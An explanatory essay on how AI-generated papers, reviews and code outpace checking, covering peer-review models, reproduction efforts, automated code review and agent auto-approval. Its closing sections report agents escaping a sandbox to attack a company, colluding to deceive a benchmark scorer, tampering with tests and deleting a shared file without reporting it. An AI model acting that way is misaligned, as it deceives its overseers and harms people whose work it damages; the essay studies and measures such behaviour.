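The bunching of ICLR papers suggests a problem that extra reviewers wouldn't solve, since papers can become harder to tell apart even when reviewers have enough time. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) examines one way this can happen. Ambitious studies used to be hard to produce, so editors could treat ambition as a sign of quality, just as the effort of research once kept out fakes. That sign becomes unreliable when ambitious studies are easy to produce.

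Suppose a weak researcher would spend up to 10 hours to have a paper reviewed as major work, but making it broad enough to qualify takes 12, so the researcher doesn't try. If AI cuts that to 6 hours, imitating major work becomes worthwhile. An editor could restore the deterrent by requiring papers to be twice as broad, but reviewers would then have twice as much to check in the genuine ones.

Achim's model makes this argument general. Its main assumptions are:

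- Researchers know how promising their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how much the paper attempts.
- Technology makes work of any given scope cheaper, until it costs almost nothing.
- Broader papers take more reviewer time to verify, with no upper limit.
- An hour of reviewing costs the reviewer as much as ever, and reviewers volunteer more hours when each hour establishes more scientific value.

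Even the best possible rule for deciding how closely to review papers of different scope wastes some reviewer time. Close review makes a paper more valuable to its author, so reviewing ambitious papers closely makes them more attractive to imitate. The editor therefore has to review strong work less closely than it deserves, and weak work more closely, to give weaker researchers a reason to submit modest papers.

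As writing gets easier, these distortions grow. Beyond some level of technology, the amount of verified knowledge (the expected scientific value that review establishes) stops rising and may fall. Reviewers notice that an hour of their time achieves less and volunteer fewer hours, which makes the loss larger. In one version of the model, if 1% more reviewer time yields 0.5% more verified knowledge, this withdrawal increases the original loss by a third. The decline may level off if the editor gives up telling researchers apart and reviews them all alike. Under additional conditions, the decline continues indefinitely.

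If the editor could observe quality directly, easier writing would instead increase verified knowledge and reviewer time, or at worst leave them unchanged, because nobody could gain by imitating stronger work. The number of researchers and the effort required to review a paper are the same in both cases, so the harm comes from the editor's inability to see quality. It would occur even if the number of submissions never grew.

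Achim proves that such a threshold exists in the model but doesn't estimate where it lies or whether science has reached it. The result depends on AI making papers easier to write without making them easier to check. Achim shows that faster verification, or better information about a paper before review, would raise both verified knowledge and reviewer time. Because AI saves researchers effort in writing, society could still gain overall even if journals verified less.

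The first step of the argument, that signals weaken when they become easier to produce, has better evidence. Achim cites Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that sophisticated writing predicted success in publication for papers written without AI, but predicted failure for papers written with it. Galdin and Silbert found that AI made tailored job applications less informative, and that employers became worse at identifying strong candidates. Neither study measured verified knowledge or looked for a threshold. Prose style is also easier to fake than scope, because a broad study needs results as well as good writing.

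*Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) presents a model in which authors divide their effort between polish and substance, and reviewers may reward both. In the model, a journal encourages more substantive work than an automated validity check alone would, as long as reviewers' reward for polish, relative to their reward for substance, stays below a limit. That limit falls as polish becomes easier to produce, if competition for research resources stays the same. Reviewers who have always given a little credit for good writing could therefore begin to do harm without changing their habits, because authors would find it easier to earn that credit than to improve the research.

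Reviewers seem to reward polished writing. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists rated working papers higher after a language editor had revised them. Some of the increase may have been deserved, because clear writing can make a real contribution easier to see.

Their model also includes junk submissions, which may be fabricated, mistaken or merely insignificant. These can make a journal's reputation collapse suddenly. Readers value the journal's endorsement according to the share of endorsed papers that are genuine. If too much junk gets through, the endorsement loses value and some honest authors stop submitting, which lowers the genuine share and drives more of them away. Past a tipping point, no equilibrium remains in which honest authors take part. The model doesn't estimate that point for any actual journal.

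### What overloaded readers check

People who want to use a published paper need to check it too. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models a reader who can ignore a paper, verify it, or trust it without checking. The reader knows only the author's reputation, defined as the probability that the author's paper is correct.

Suppose a reader gains 1 from using a correct result, loses 2 from using a wrong one, and spends 0.2 in effort on checking. If an author's reputation suggests a 90% chance of being right, trusting the paper brings an expected benefit of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Checking it first brings 0.9 − 0.2, also 0.7. Readers therefore trust authors with reputations above 90% and check those between 20% and 90%. They ignore authors below 20%, because the expected gain from a correct result is less than the effort of checking.

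When writing takes less effort, more papers compete for the same hours of attention, so readers give up more by checking any one of them. When this checking cost is 0.5, they check only papers by authors with reputations between 50% and 75%. When it reaches two-thirds, they check nothing, trusting every author above 67% and ignoring the rest. As the effort of writing approaches zero, the number of papers readers check stays constant while the total grows, so the share they check shrinks towards zero.

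Journals can behave the same way if editors reject unknown authors without review and accept established ones with little scrutiny. Kuhle cites an experiment on a paper by a Nobel laureate and a junior researcher. Of the referees who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name. This is strong evidence that referees rely on reputation, but it doesn't show that they rely on it more when they are overloaded, which is the model's distinctive prediction.

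The result reverses if AI reduces the time needed to verify a paper by a larger proportion than it reduces the effort needed to write one. Readers then check a wider range of authors, and unknown researchers get more attention than they do now.

### When checkers share their mistakes

A reader who can't check many papers may ask an AI what the literature as a whole concludes. The case for doing so goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician who studied juries. If each juror has an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time with three jurors and 99% of the time with eleven. But if all eleven make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as one juror.

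Most real groups of checkers fall between these extremes. If *n* equally accurate checkers give scores whose errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their scores reduces random error as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them can be worth more than two. This applies to reviewers trained in the same school of thought, and to automated graders built on the same AI model.

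Kuhle applies the idea to a literature in which a share *m* of papers simply repeat one AI's answer to a yes-or-no question. Authors of the remaining papers work carefully and independently, and each has a probability *q* of being right. If the AI is wrong, the only correct papers are the careful ones that got the answer right, which make up *q*(1 − *m*) of the literature. They form a majority only if

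*m* < 1 − 1/(2*q*).

With *q* at 80%, the limit is 37.5%. Below it, a summary of a large literature is almost certain to be right, because correct papers outnumber incorrect ones even when the AI is wrong. Above it, the summary gives the AI's answer, so if the AI is right 90% of the time, the summary's error rate jumps from almost zero to 10%. That is still better than one careful paper, which is wrong 20% of the time. But everyone who relies on the summary now makes the same error, so they can't detect it by comparing their conclusions.

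The limit falls if journals also use the AI as a reviewer. Suppose it accepts every paper that agrees with it, and only a fraction *d* of those that disagree. When the AI is wrong, the correct papers are the ones that disagree, so its reviews remove the evidence that could correct it. The limit becomes

*m* < 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *d*)).

If the AI accepts half of the papers that disagree with it, the limit drops from 37.5% to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, its answer prevails even when no author has used AI. A summary based on unreviewed papers would be more reliable.

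These limits depend on pessimistic assumptions. Kuhle's AI reviewer is just as likely to reject a correct dissenting paper as a mistaken one, but a reviewer that could rerun the code or check the proof would accept more of the correct ones. Authors who write with AI may also reach their own conclusions, and if only half of them adopt the AI's answer, the first limit doubles to 75%. No one has tested these limits on a real body of research.

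The premise that AI models share errors has better support. Kuhle cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. How far this exceeds chance depends on how many wrong answers were available. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them, so a second AI grader from another company may make the same mistakes as the first.

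A developer can measure the overlap on work whose faults are already known. Two graders that each miss 20% of faults would miss only 4% in common if their errors were independent. If they miss 15% in common, the second grader catches only a quarter of what the first misses.

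## What happened once AI wrote both papers and reviews?

Publishers received many more papers in 2025 than in 2024, according to figures collected by Achim. Elsevier received more than 4.2 million submissions, up about a fifth from 3.5 million, and Springer Nature received 3.1 million, up more than 30%. Together, the two companies received about 1.4 million more submissions than the year before, though a paper counts again each time its author tries another journal. Submissions to arXiv rose by 14.3%, to 284,486. By comparison, the number of published papers grew by roughly 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

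Machine-learning conferences grew faster still. According to Scott's *AI Can Create Faster Than You Can Review*, ICML, one of the largest, received 23,918 submissions in 2026 and accepted 6,352, about twice as many as the year before. ICLR received about 19,000 submissions for 2026. A social-media post by Hiemstra (2026) gives a figure of 60,000 for 2027 and repeats a claim that this is more than in all the conference's earlier years combined.

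In data from a major submission system that Achim cites, researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024, so editors went from sending about two invitations for each acceptance to sending between four and five. The number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, so researchers as a group were probably doing about as much reviewing as before. The decline in response to invitations also predates AI writing tools. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

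### More papers per author

Several things could have caused the recent rise in submissions. To find out how much AI writing contributes, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, followed individual authors. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). To detect AI writing, they compared the words in abstracts written before 2023 with those in GPT-3.5 rewrites of the same abstracts, then estimated which kind of text later abstracts resembled.

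The team counted authors as AI adopters from the first paper the detector flagged, and compared their output before and after that paper with the output of similar authors who had no flagged papers. It left out core AI research, which was growing quickly for other reasons. After adopting AI, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN.

The gains ranged from 24% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This fits the idea that AI helps most where writing in English had been slow and difficult. Some of the extra papers may therefore report sound research that would otherwise have appeared later, or not at all.

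Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. An author who posts more abstracts in a productive year gives the detector more chances to flag one, so the start of a busy period could look like the adoption of AI. The detector also misses authors who edit AI text heavily. On the other hand, the data end in June 2024, and newer models can do far more than draft an abstract.

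Gartenberg and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), found that submissions to one journal, *Organization Science*, rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT. Submissions with little or no AI text fell over the same period, so papers with more AI text accounted for all the growth. By February 2026, most submissions contained some AI text.

Kusumegi and colleagues scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a lower chance in AI-assisted ones. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 followed the same pattern. Complexity is not quite the same as polish, and the *Organization Science* study found that AI-written manuscripts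 were harder to read and contained more jargon.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak science. But reviewers gave those papers lower scores, when a good disguise should have raised them. Reviewers either saw through the prose once they read the paper, or disliked text that sounded like AI and marked it down regardless of the science. In both cases the immediate loss falls on editors, who have to decide within minutes which papers deserve a full review. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would undo some of AI's benefit to researchers outside the English-speaking world.

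### Real data, false findings

AI has also made it easier to produce a kind of paper that contains no fabrication. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes data on the health, diet and blood tests of thousands of Americans. Anyone can download the data, choose one measurement and one disease, and test whether the two are correlated. An AI model can write the code and then the paper. Each new pair can become another paper, just as each new pairing of a gene and a cancer did for the mills described earlier.

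*Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science* (Richardson and Spick, 2025) describes a flood of such papers based on NHANES, the UK Biobank and the US database of reported drug side effects. Richardson and Spick write that the papers often use real data and suitable statistical methods but still add false discoveries to the literature.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 pairs of measurements and diseases, and only 20 of the pairs are really connected. By the usual standard, a test of an unconnected pair has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result. If the tests detect 80% of the real connections, the researchers get 16 true findings and 49 false ones (5% of 980). They write up all 65 and discard the rest. Three-quarters of the resulting papers are wrong, although nobody invented a number or ran a test incorrectly.

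The standard statistical correction for this is to demand much stronger evidence when someone runs many tests. A reviewer can't apply it to a paper that reports only one test. The other 999 may be on the author's computer, or spread among hundreds of authors who have never met.

The checks for fraud don't help here, because these papers usually have no laboratory images to match or gene sequences to look up. An author can easily meet Seifert's demand for raw data by sending a link to a government website. Even a true finding may be useless, since thousands of measurements in a large survey are weakly related through age, income or smoking.

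### AI-written reviews

Reviewers have the same tools as authors. ICLR publishes its reviews, and in late 2025 Pangram, which sells AI-text detection software, ran its detector on the papers and reviews for the 2026 conference. *Flooded Zones Part 1* reports that Pangram classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. If 15,899 is 21% of the reviews, there were about 75,700 in total. Pangram gives 70,000, which may be a loose rounding.

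The finding would change little if the detector made some mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the reviews that people wrote and caught every AI-generated one, the true share would be about 20%. If it wrongly flagged 5%, the share would be about 17%, and any AI reviews it missed would raise that figure. It is harder to tell how much of a reviewer's own judgement is behind a "fully AI-generated" review. One reviewer may have read the paper closely and asked a chatbot to turn rough notes into paragraphs, while another may have uploaded the paper without opening it, and the detector could flag both reviews.

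Reviewers seem to have handed over more of their writing to AI than authors did. Pangram found that 61% of the submissions were mostly human-written and that AI wrote more than half the text in 9%. Several hundred submissions, less than 5% of the total, were fully AI-generated. The difference between reviewers and authors makes sense because authors put their names on their papers and want them accepted, whereas reviewers are usually anonymous and unpaid.

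If AI reviews were distributed at random among papers with four reviews each, about 61% of papers would have had at least one (1 − 0.79<sup>4</sup>). About a fifth would have had two or more, which may have come from the same model and contained the same mistakes.

One way to judge the quality of AI reviews is to have the same model review the same paper more than once. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI-generated reviews of ICLR papers. GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent model tested, gave the same score in ten repeated evaluations for 56.5% of the papers.

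Ten matching scores is a demanding test, so that result is better than it sounds. A model that gave its usual score 94% of the time would pass on only about 54% of papers. Human reviewers of the same ICLR paper agree far less than that. But consistency can't establish accuracy, because a model that gave every paper six out of ten would be perfectly consistent and still useless.

ICML 2026 applied different policies on the use of language models in reviewing. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) cites a study that found scores differed by just 0.002 points between the policies. AI help apparently didn't make reviewers more lenient on average, but if reviewers ignored the rules, we can learn little about AI's effect from the comparison. The average could also hide offsetting errors, with weak papers scored too high and strong ones too low. Some authors have tried to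 manipulate AI reviewers into giving favourable reviews.

AI can also do the research itself, though not always well enough to satisfy reviewers. Scott describes a Princeton study in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced papers that NeurIPS rejected. The agents committed to weak approaches and could not abandon them.

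But one study can't show how often AI-written papers get through. Raphael Wimmer, a researcher at the University of Regensburg, used an OpenAI writing tool to write up an experiment he had never performed, which took 54 seconds. Reviewers who trusted that the experiment had happened and judged only whether its methods suited the question would have had little to object to.

### Rerunning a conference's papers

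In machine learning, a checker can often rerun a paper's experiments as well as read about them, because they run on computers. Between 15 July and 2 August 2026, the AI company Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a maker of research software, organised an attempt to reproduce the papers accepted at ICML. According to the organisers' page, Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), each participant chose a paper, had a coding agent test its claims one at a time, and published a logbook of the experiments, shortcuts and failures. An automated grader, the Logbook Judge, then gave a verdict on each claim.

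Hugging Face awarded two points for fully reproducing a claim, two for fully refuting it, and one for a small-scale test. Participants therefore had no reason to prefer reproducing a claim to refuting it, but they did have a reason to reach a definite verdict, since an inconclusive test earned nothing.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, about a third of those accepted. The grader found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers held up completely. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers, or about 510. Many of the remaining attempts were inconclusive, often because the authors had not released their code or data or because the test was too small.

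Some of the errors were serious. The agents found a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code optimised a different quantity from the one its theory described. Scott also describes a mistake in the proof of a "spotlight" paper, one the conference had singled out for attention. One of its reviewers had admitted that he "did not check all the proofs carefully". Authors have confirmed several findings and begun corrections.

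But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and closer review overturned some of the claimed refutations. The 23% presumably includes papers with conflicting verdicts. If so, nearly half of the roughly 510 papers with a damaging verdict also had a favourable one from another team. Conflicts could arise only for papers that more than one team attempted.

A commenter who had gone through the published verdicts described how one conflict came about, in a forum reply to ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard. A paper stated that a mathematical result held for values of a quantity, α, up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested exactly 2/3 and found that the result failed. Another participant tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, and dismissed a miss at 0.66 as an effect of slow convergence. The grader accepted ProCreations' logbook as a refutation and the other participant's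 as a confirmation.

The grader worked as intended. Its task was to judge whether each logbook supported its own conclusion, and both did. Comparing the logbooks was not part of that task. The commenter counted 405 claims with opposite verdicts, and the same AI model had graded every logbook. A majority vote would not have been a reliable fix, because ten more participants could have tested the easy values and outvoted the participant who tested the hard one.

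The 23% also can't be generalized to the whole conference, because participants chose their papers and may have avoided those that needed expensive equipment or had no code. SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, avoided this self-selection by reviewing all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had selected for talks, though these were fewer than 1% of submissions. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), says that SAI's agents completed reproduction attempts on 105 of them. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight.

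These numbers are low, but a claim that an agent can't reproduce is not necessarily false. Some code would not run, some files were missing, and four papers relied on AI models that their owners had since withdrawn. When SAI left out experiments that had never run, had stopped early or had exceeded the limits of its hardware, the median share of claims reproduced rose from under 30% to between 42% and 50%. Other failures were harder to excuse. One paper said its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%.

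SAI also estimated the cost of rerunning each paper in full at Google's computing prices. The median was about $8,900. Seventeen papers would have cost more than $100,000 each, including one at nearly $2.2 million, so the average was at least $36,000. No volunteer reviewer could pay that, and a conference with 6,352 accepted papers would struggle to. Authors who release no code avoid this check, so a conference that punished failed reproductions without requiring code would give authors a reason to keep their code private.

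### The case for AI checkers

Much checking doesn't require a full rerun, and the optimists have good evidence on this point. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. A second pass tried to refute the first pass's findings. The system reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with available code and rated 388 of them medium or high severity. For each discrepancy, it cited the relevant places in the paper and the code so that a person could check it quickly.

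Eleven researchers then examined 120 of the findings. They judged 1.7% to be incorrect, and 10% to be incorrect or trivial. Few human reviewers would open the code at all, and fewer would check it that accurately. If a person needed ten minutes to confirm each finding, a typical paper with seven findings would take a little over an hour. Nobody had a complete list of the problems, so we don't know how many the agent missed.

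*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured missed errors directly, using a benchmark of known errors in policy research. The first "reasoning" models, about eighteen months earlier, had caught around 30% of them. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July one caught 99%. Over the previous year, the lowest price of catching half the errors with a model fell about ninetyfold. If the price keeps falling at anything like that rate, checking could catch up with writing, and several of the models of overload predict that review would then improve.

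The 99% comes from papers that each contained a single error, of a type the benchmark's makers had already catalogued. A checker could also reach 99% by flagging everything as an error, and the study measured false alarms on an earlier model, not on the one that reached 99%. K-Dense, a company that promotes AI for science, reports that agents can rerun about 78% of papers but score near 21% on the broader task of judging whether a result is sound.

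AI can now check published research on a scale that no team of people could plausibly match. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an AI system on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, describes another project, in which a checker built on GPT-5 found at least one objective error in 99.2% of papers from leading AI venues, with an average of 4.7 per paper.

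When a checker flags nearly every paper, a flag no longer helps an editor choose between them. The editor needs to know which errors change a conclusion. The GPT-5 checker flagged errors that might affect how readers interpret the results in 31% of NeurIPS papers and 24% of ICLR papers. Somebody would have to confirm each case, but the flags make it much easier to know where to look.

A rerun would not catch the survey-mining papers, however, because the data are public, the code works, and an agent would get exactly the published result. To find the problem, a checker would have to collect the hundreds of papers that draw on the same survey, estimate how many pairs of variables their authors had tested in total, and work out which findings would hold up after correcting for that many tests. No reviewer has time for that, but an AI system might if a journal asked it to judge the papers together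 instead of one by one.

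## How is AI output checked now, and where does checking fall behind?

Most AI output is never submitted to a journal, but it goes through other checks, from training to the moment somebody accepts the result. Each check has a rough counterpart in scientific publishing. Software is the best place to see how well these checks are keeping up, because programmers record every change to their code and who reviewed it.

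### From training to approval

The first check happens during training. People compare a model's answers and mark the better ones. They can't rate millions of answers, so developers use these ratings to train an automated grader, which scores the rest. For code, developers can also run tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right results. This scoring resembles peer review, but it influences the model far more than a reviewer influences a researcher, who can ignore a bad review. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including mistakes the grader misses.

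Before releasing a model, developers run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Users trust the model's answers to new questions because it scored well on these tasks, much as employers trust a paper because Scopus lists its journal.

Other checks run while the model is in use. Software can read an agent's written reasoning, examine the model's internal activity, or inspect a command just before the agent runs it. Trębacz (2025), in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes these as parts of a stack, because no single method is enough. Blocking a risky command resembles screening submissions, while reading an agent's logs afterwards is closer to what PubPeer's commenters do.

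The last check is approval. A programmer decides whether to merge an agent's change into the project's main code, much as an editor decides whether to accept a paper. *From Assisted to Autonomous* (Hingel, 2026) reports that by July 2026 five leading coding agents could plan, write, test and revise a change, but left merging to a person. Programmers can remove merged code that proves faulty, usually much faster than a journal can retract a paper, but somebody has to notice the fault first.

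### How much code there is to read

In April 2026 Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers had to approve it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares this with a survey by the software company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the survey used a broader definition and relied on people's own estimates.

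The number of changes is rising too. Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's weekly total had more than doubled since the last quarter of 2025. If its reviewing hours had stayed the same, each change would now get less than half as much human attention.

Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, and that review took 91% longer. The company did not assign AI use at random, so other differences between the teams may explain part of the gap.

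Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This figure doesn't measure how many changes a person checked, because an engineer who told an agent what to build and then merged the result unread would presumably still have steered the change.

Leaving AI-written code unread would matter less if the code were reliably sound. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) cites a 2025 Veracode report in which AI-written code passed security checks only 55% of the time. Veracode sells such checks, and the models it tested are now old. The figure is also hard to interpret without a comparable rate for human programmers, who write insecure code too.

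### OpenAI's automated reviewer

OpenAI has an AI model review every change to its internal code. The reviewer is part of Codex, the company's coding agent, and can search the whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in an article also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They define the value of a comment as

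P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking the comment) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose a correct comment saves 120 minutes of later repairs, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30. If 80% of comments are correct, each comment saves 80 minutes on average (96 − 10 − 6). If 20% are correct, each loses 10 minutes on average (24 − 10 − 24), and the programmer would be better off without the reviewer. The break-even point is about 27%.

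Automated graders used in training need a different balance from reviewers of real code. No person has to read the graders' output, so they can flag far more possible mistakes. They can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues therefore train graders and reviewers separately.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Programmers alter the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. The rate may be lower because the reviewer is less accurate on AI-written code, or because programmers take less trouble over code they didn't write. Either way, the reviewer finds many problems that programmers consider worth fixing. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, but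 give no number.

The reviewer leaves no comment on the other 64% of Codex's changes, which is harder to interpret. In a test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer caught a larger share in human-written code than in Codex's. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may miss some bugs for the same reason it wrote them. The test also left out bugs that nobody had found.

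### People who approve without checking

Trębacz says that some people at OpenAI have begun to assume code is safe to deploy if the reviewer approves it. The reviewer's comments are also hard to check. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to judge them, but the engineers struggled with code they hadn't written. Trębacz once thought a comment on her own code was wrong and needed an hour's work to find out it was right, which is more time than a programmer with thirty comments to answer can spend on each.

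*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. They may have made less effort because they trusted the AI, or trusted it because they were using it for easy tasks.

Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, found no recorded human review for 54.5% of 268 merged code changes by AI agents. The figure in an earlier version was 44.3% of 230, but the index is still adding agents, so the rise may not be a trend. The index also can't show how many of these changes went unread, because GitHub records only formal reviews and the person who gave the agent its task may have read the code before merging it.

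Companies sometimes remove the human step on purpose. A coding agent normally asks permission before acting outside its sandbox, the restricted environment it works in. Users who get these requests all day have good reason to start clicking "yes" automatically. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second agent answers the requests instead. OpenAI says sessions now stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and the second agent approves around 99% of the requests it reviews.

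A 99% approval rate could come from excellent checking or from no checking at all. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and so would one that rejected one request in a hundred at random. Developers can tell the two apart by submitting actions already known to be dangerous. OpenAI did this and says the system performed well.

The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that AI should take over review completely, because the only stable arrangement is for it to both write and review. In his view, review worked because authors and reviewers moved at similar speeds. A programmer writes a few hundred careful lines a day, so a colleague can keep up, but a model writes as many in seconds. He says reviewers faced with that volume get tired, cut corners and end up approving everything.

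He is right that nobody can read everything, but people can still check the changes that would do the most damage, or a random sample of what the AI reviewer approved. Without some human checking, nobody would find out about mistakes that the writing and reviewing models share.

Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for the checking still outstanding when people start to rely on a result. Postponing a check does no harm by itself, and an unchecked idea in a notebook creates no debt until it determines the design of an experiment. They give the example of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released at different stages of verification, some of which it later revised or withdrew. OpenAI recorded the stage each result had reached, so mathematicians could at least see what still needed checking, whereas merged code often has no such record.

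### Overloaded maintainers and bug bounties

Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from anyone. The people who run them, called maintainers, are often volunteers, like peer reviewers. Some projects and companies offer bug bounties, cash rewards for reporting security flaws. A bounty gives people a reason to send plausible reports they haven't checked, just as cash bonuses for publication give people a reason to buy papers.

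The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had this problem in 2025. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's security reports were worthless AI text, and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Three or four people looked at each report, typically for half an hour and sometimes much longer. At three people and half an hour each, the team spent about 30 hours per real vulnerability (20 reports × 1.5 hours). The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026.

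AI can also find real flaws. *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that agents built by the security company XBOW submitted more than 1,060 vulnerabilities over two years through HackerOne, a site that runs bounty programmes. Good reports are worth the effort, but people still have to confirm and repair each flaw. Even if a filter removed every worthless report, a small team could still have more real ones than it could handle.

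### Reward hacking

Worthless bug reports usually come from people trying to earn money, but an AI agent can produce something similar without anyone asking for it. In reward hacking, an AI gets a high score by satisfying the check without doing the intended task. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might alter the tests or write code that works only for the inputs they use.

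This is the closest parallel to a mill paper, which also passes a check without containing the work the check was meant to verify. A mill sets out to deceive for money, whereas an agent may cheat because similar shortcuts earned high scores in training, but whoever judges the result faces much the same problem.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, the AI company that organised the ICML reruns. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) says the agents were trying to find the answers to the test.

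Users have reported milder cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users can report only the cheating they notice, so the collection can't show how common cheating is.

Controlled tests are better for that. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It tested each model in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and ran every variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

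| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and in 125 runs (25 scenarios, five times each) a rate of 0.8% would be one case of cheating. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Models from the same company also differ widely, so current training methods don't seem to make cheating unavoidable.

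The scenarios presumably offer more chances to cheat than everyday work does, so a company shouldn't expect 62.8% of its own tasks to go wrong. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers, as Faisal notes.

Cheating can badly distort a benchmark. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 runs audited. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, so more than a third of the passes were not evidence of skill. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions.

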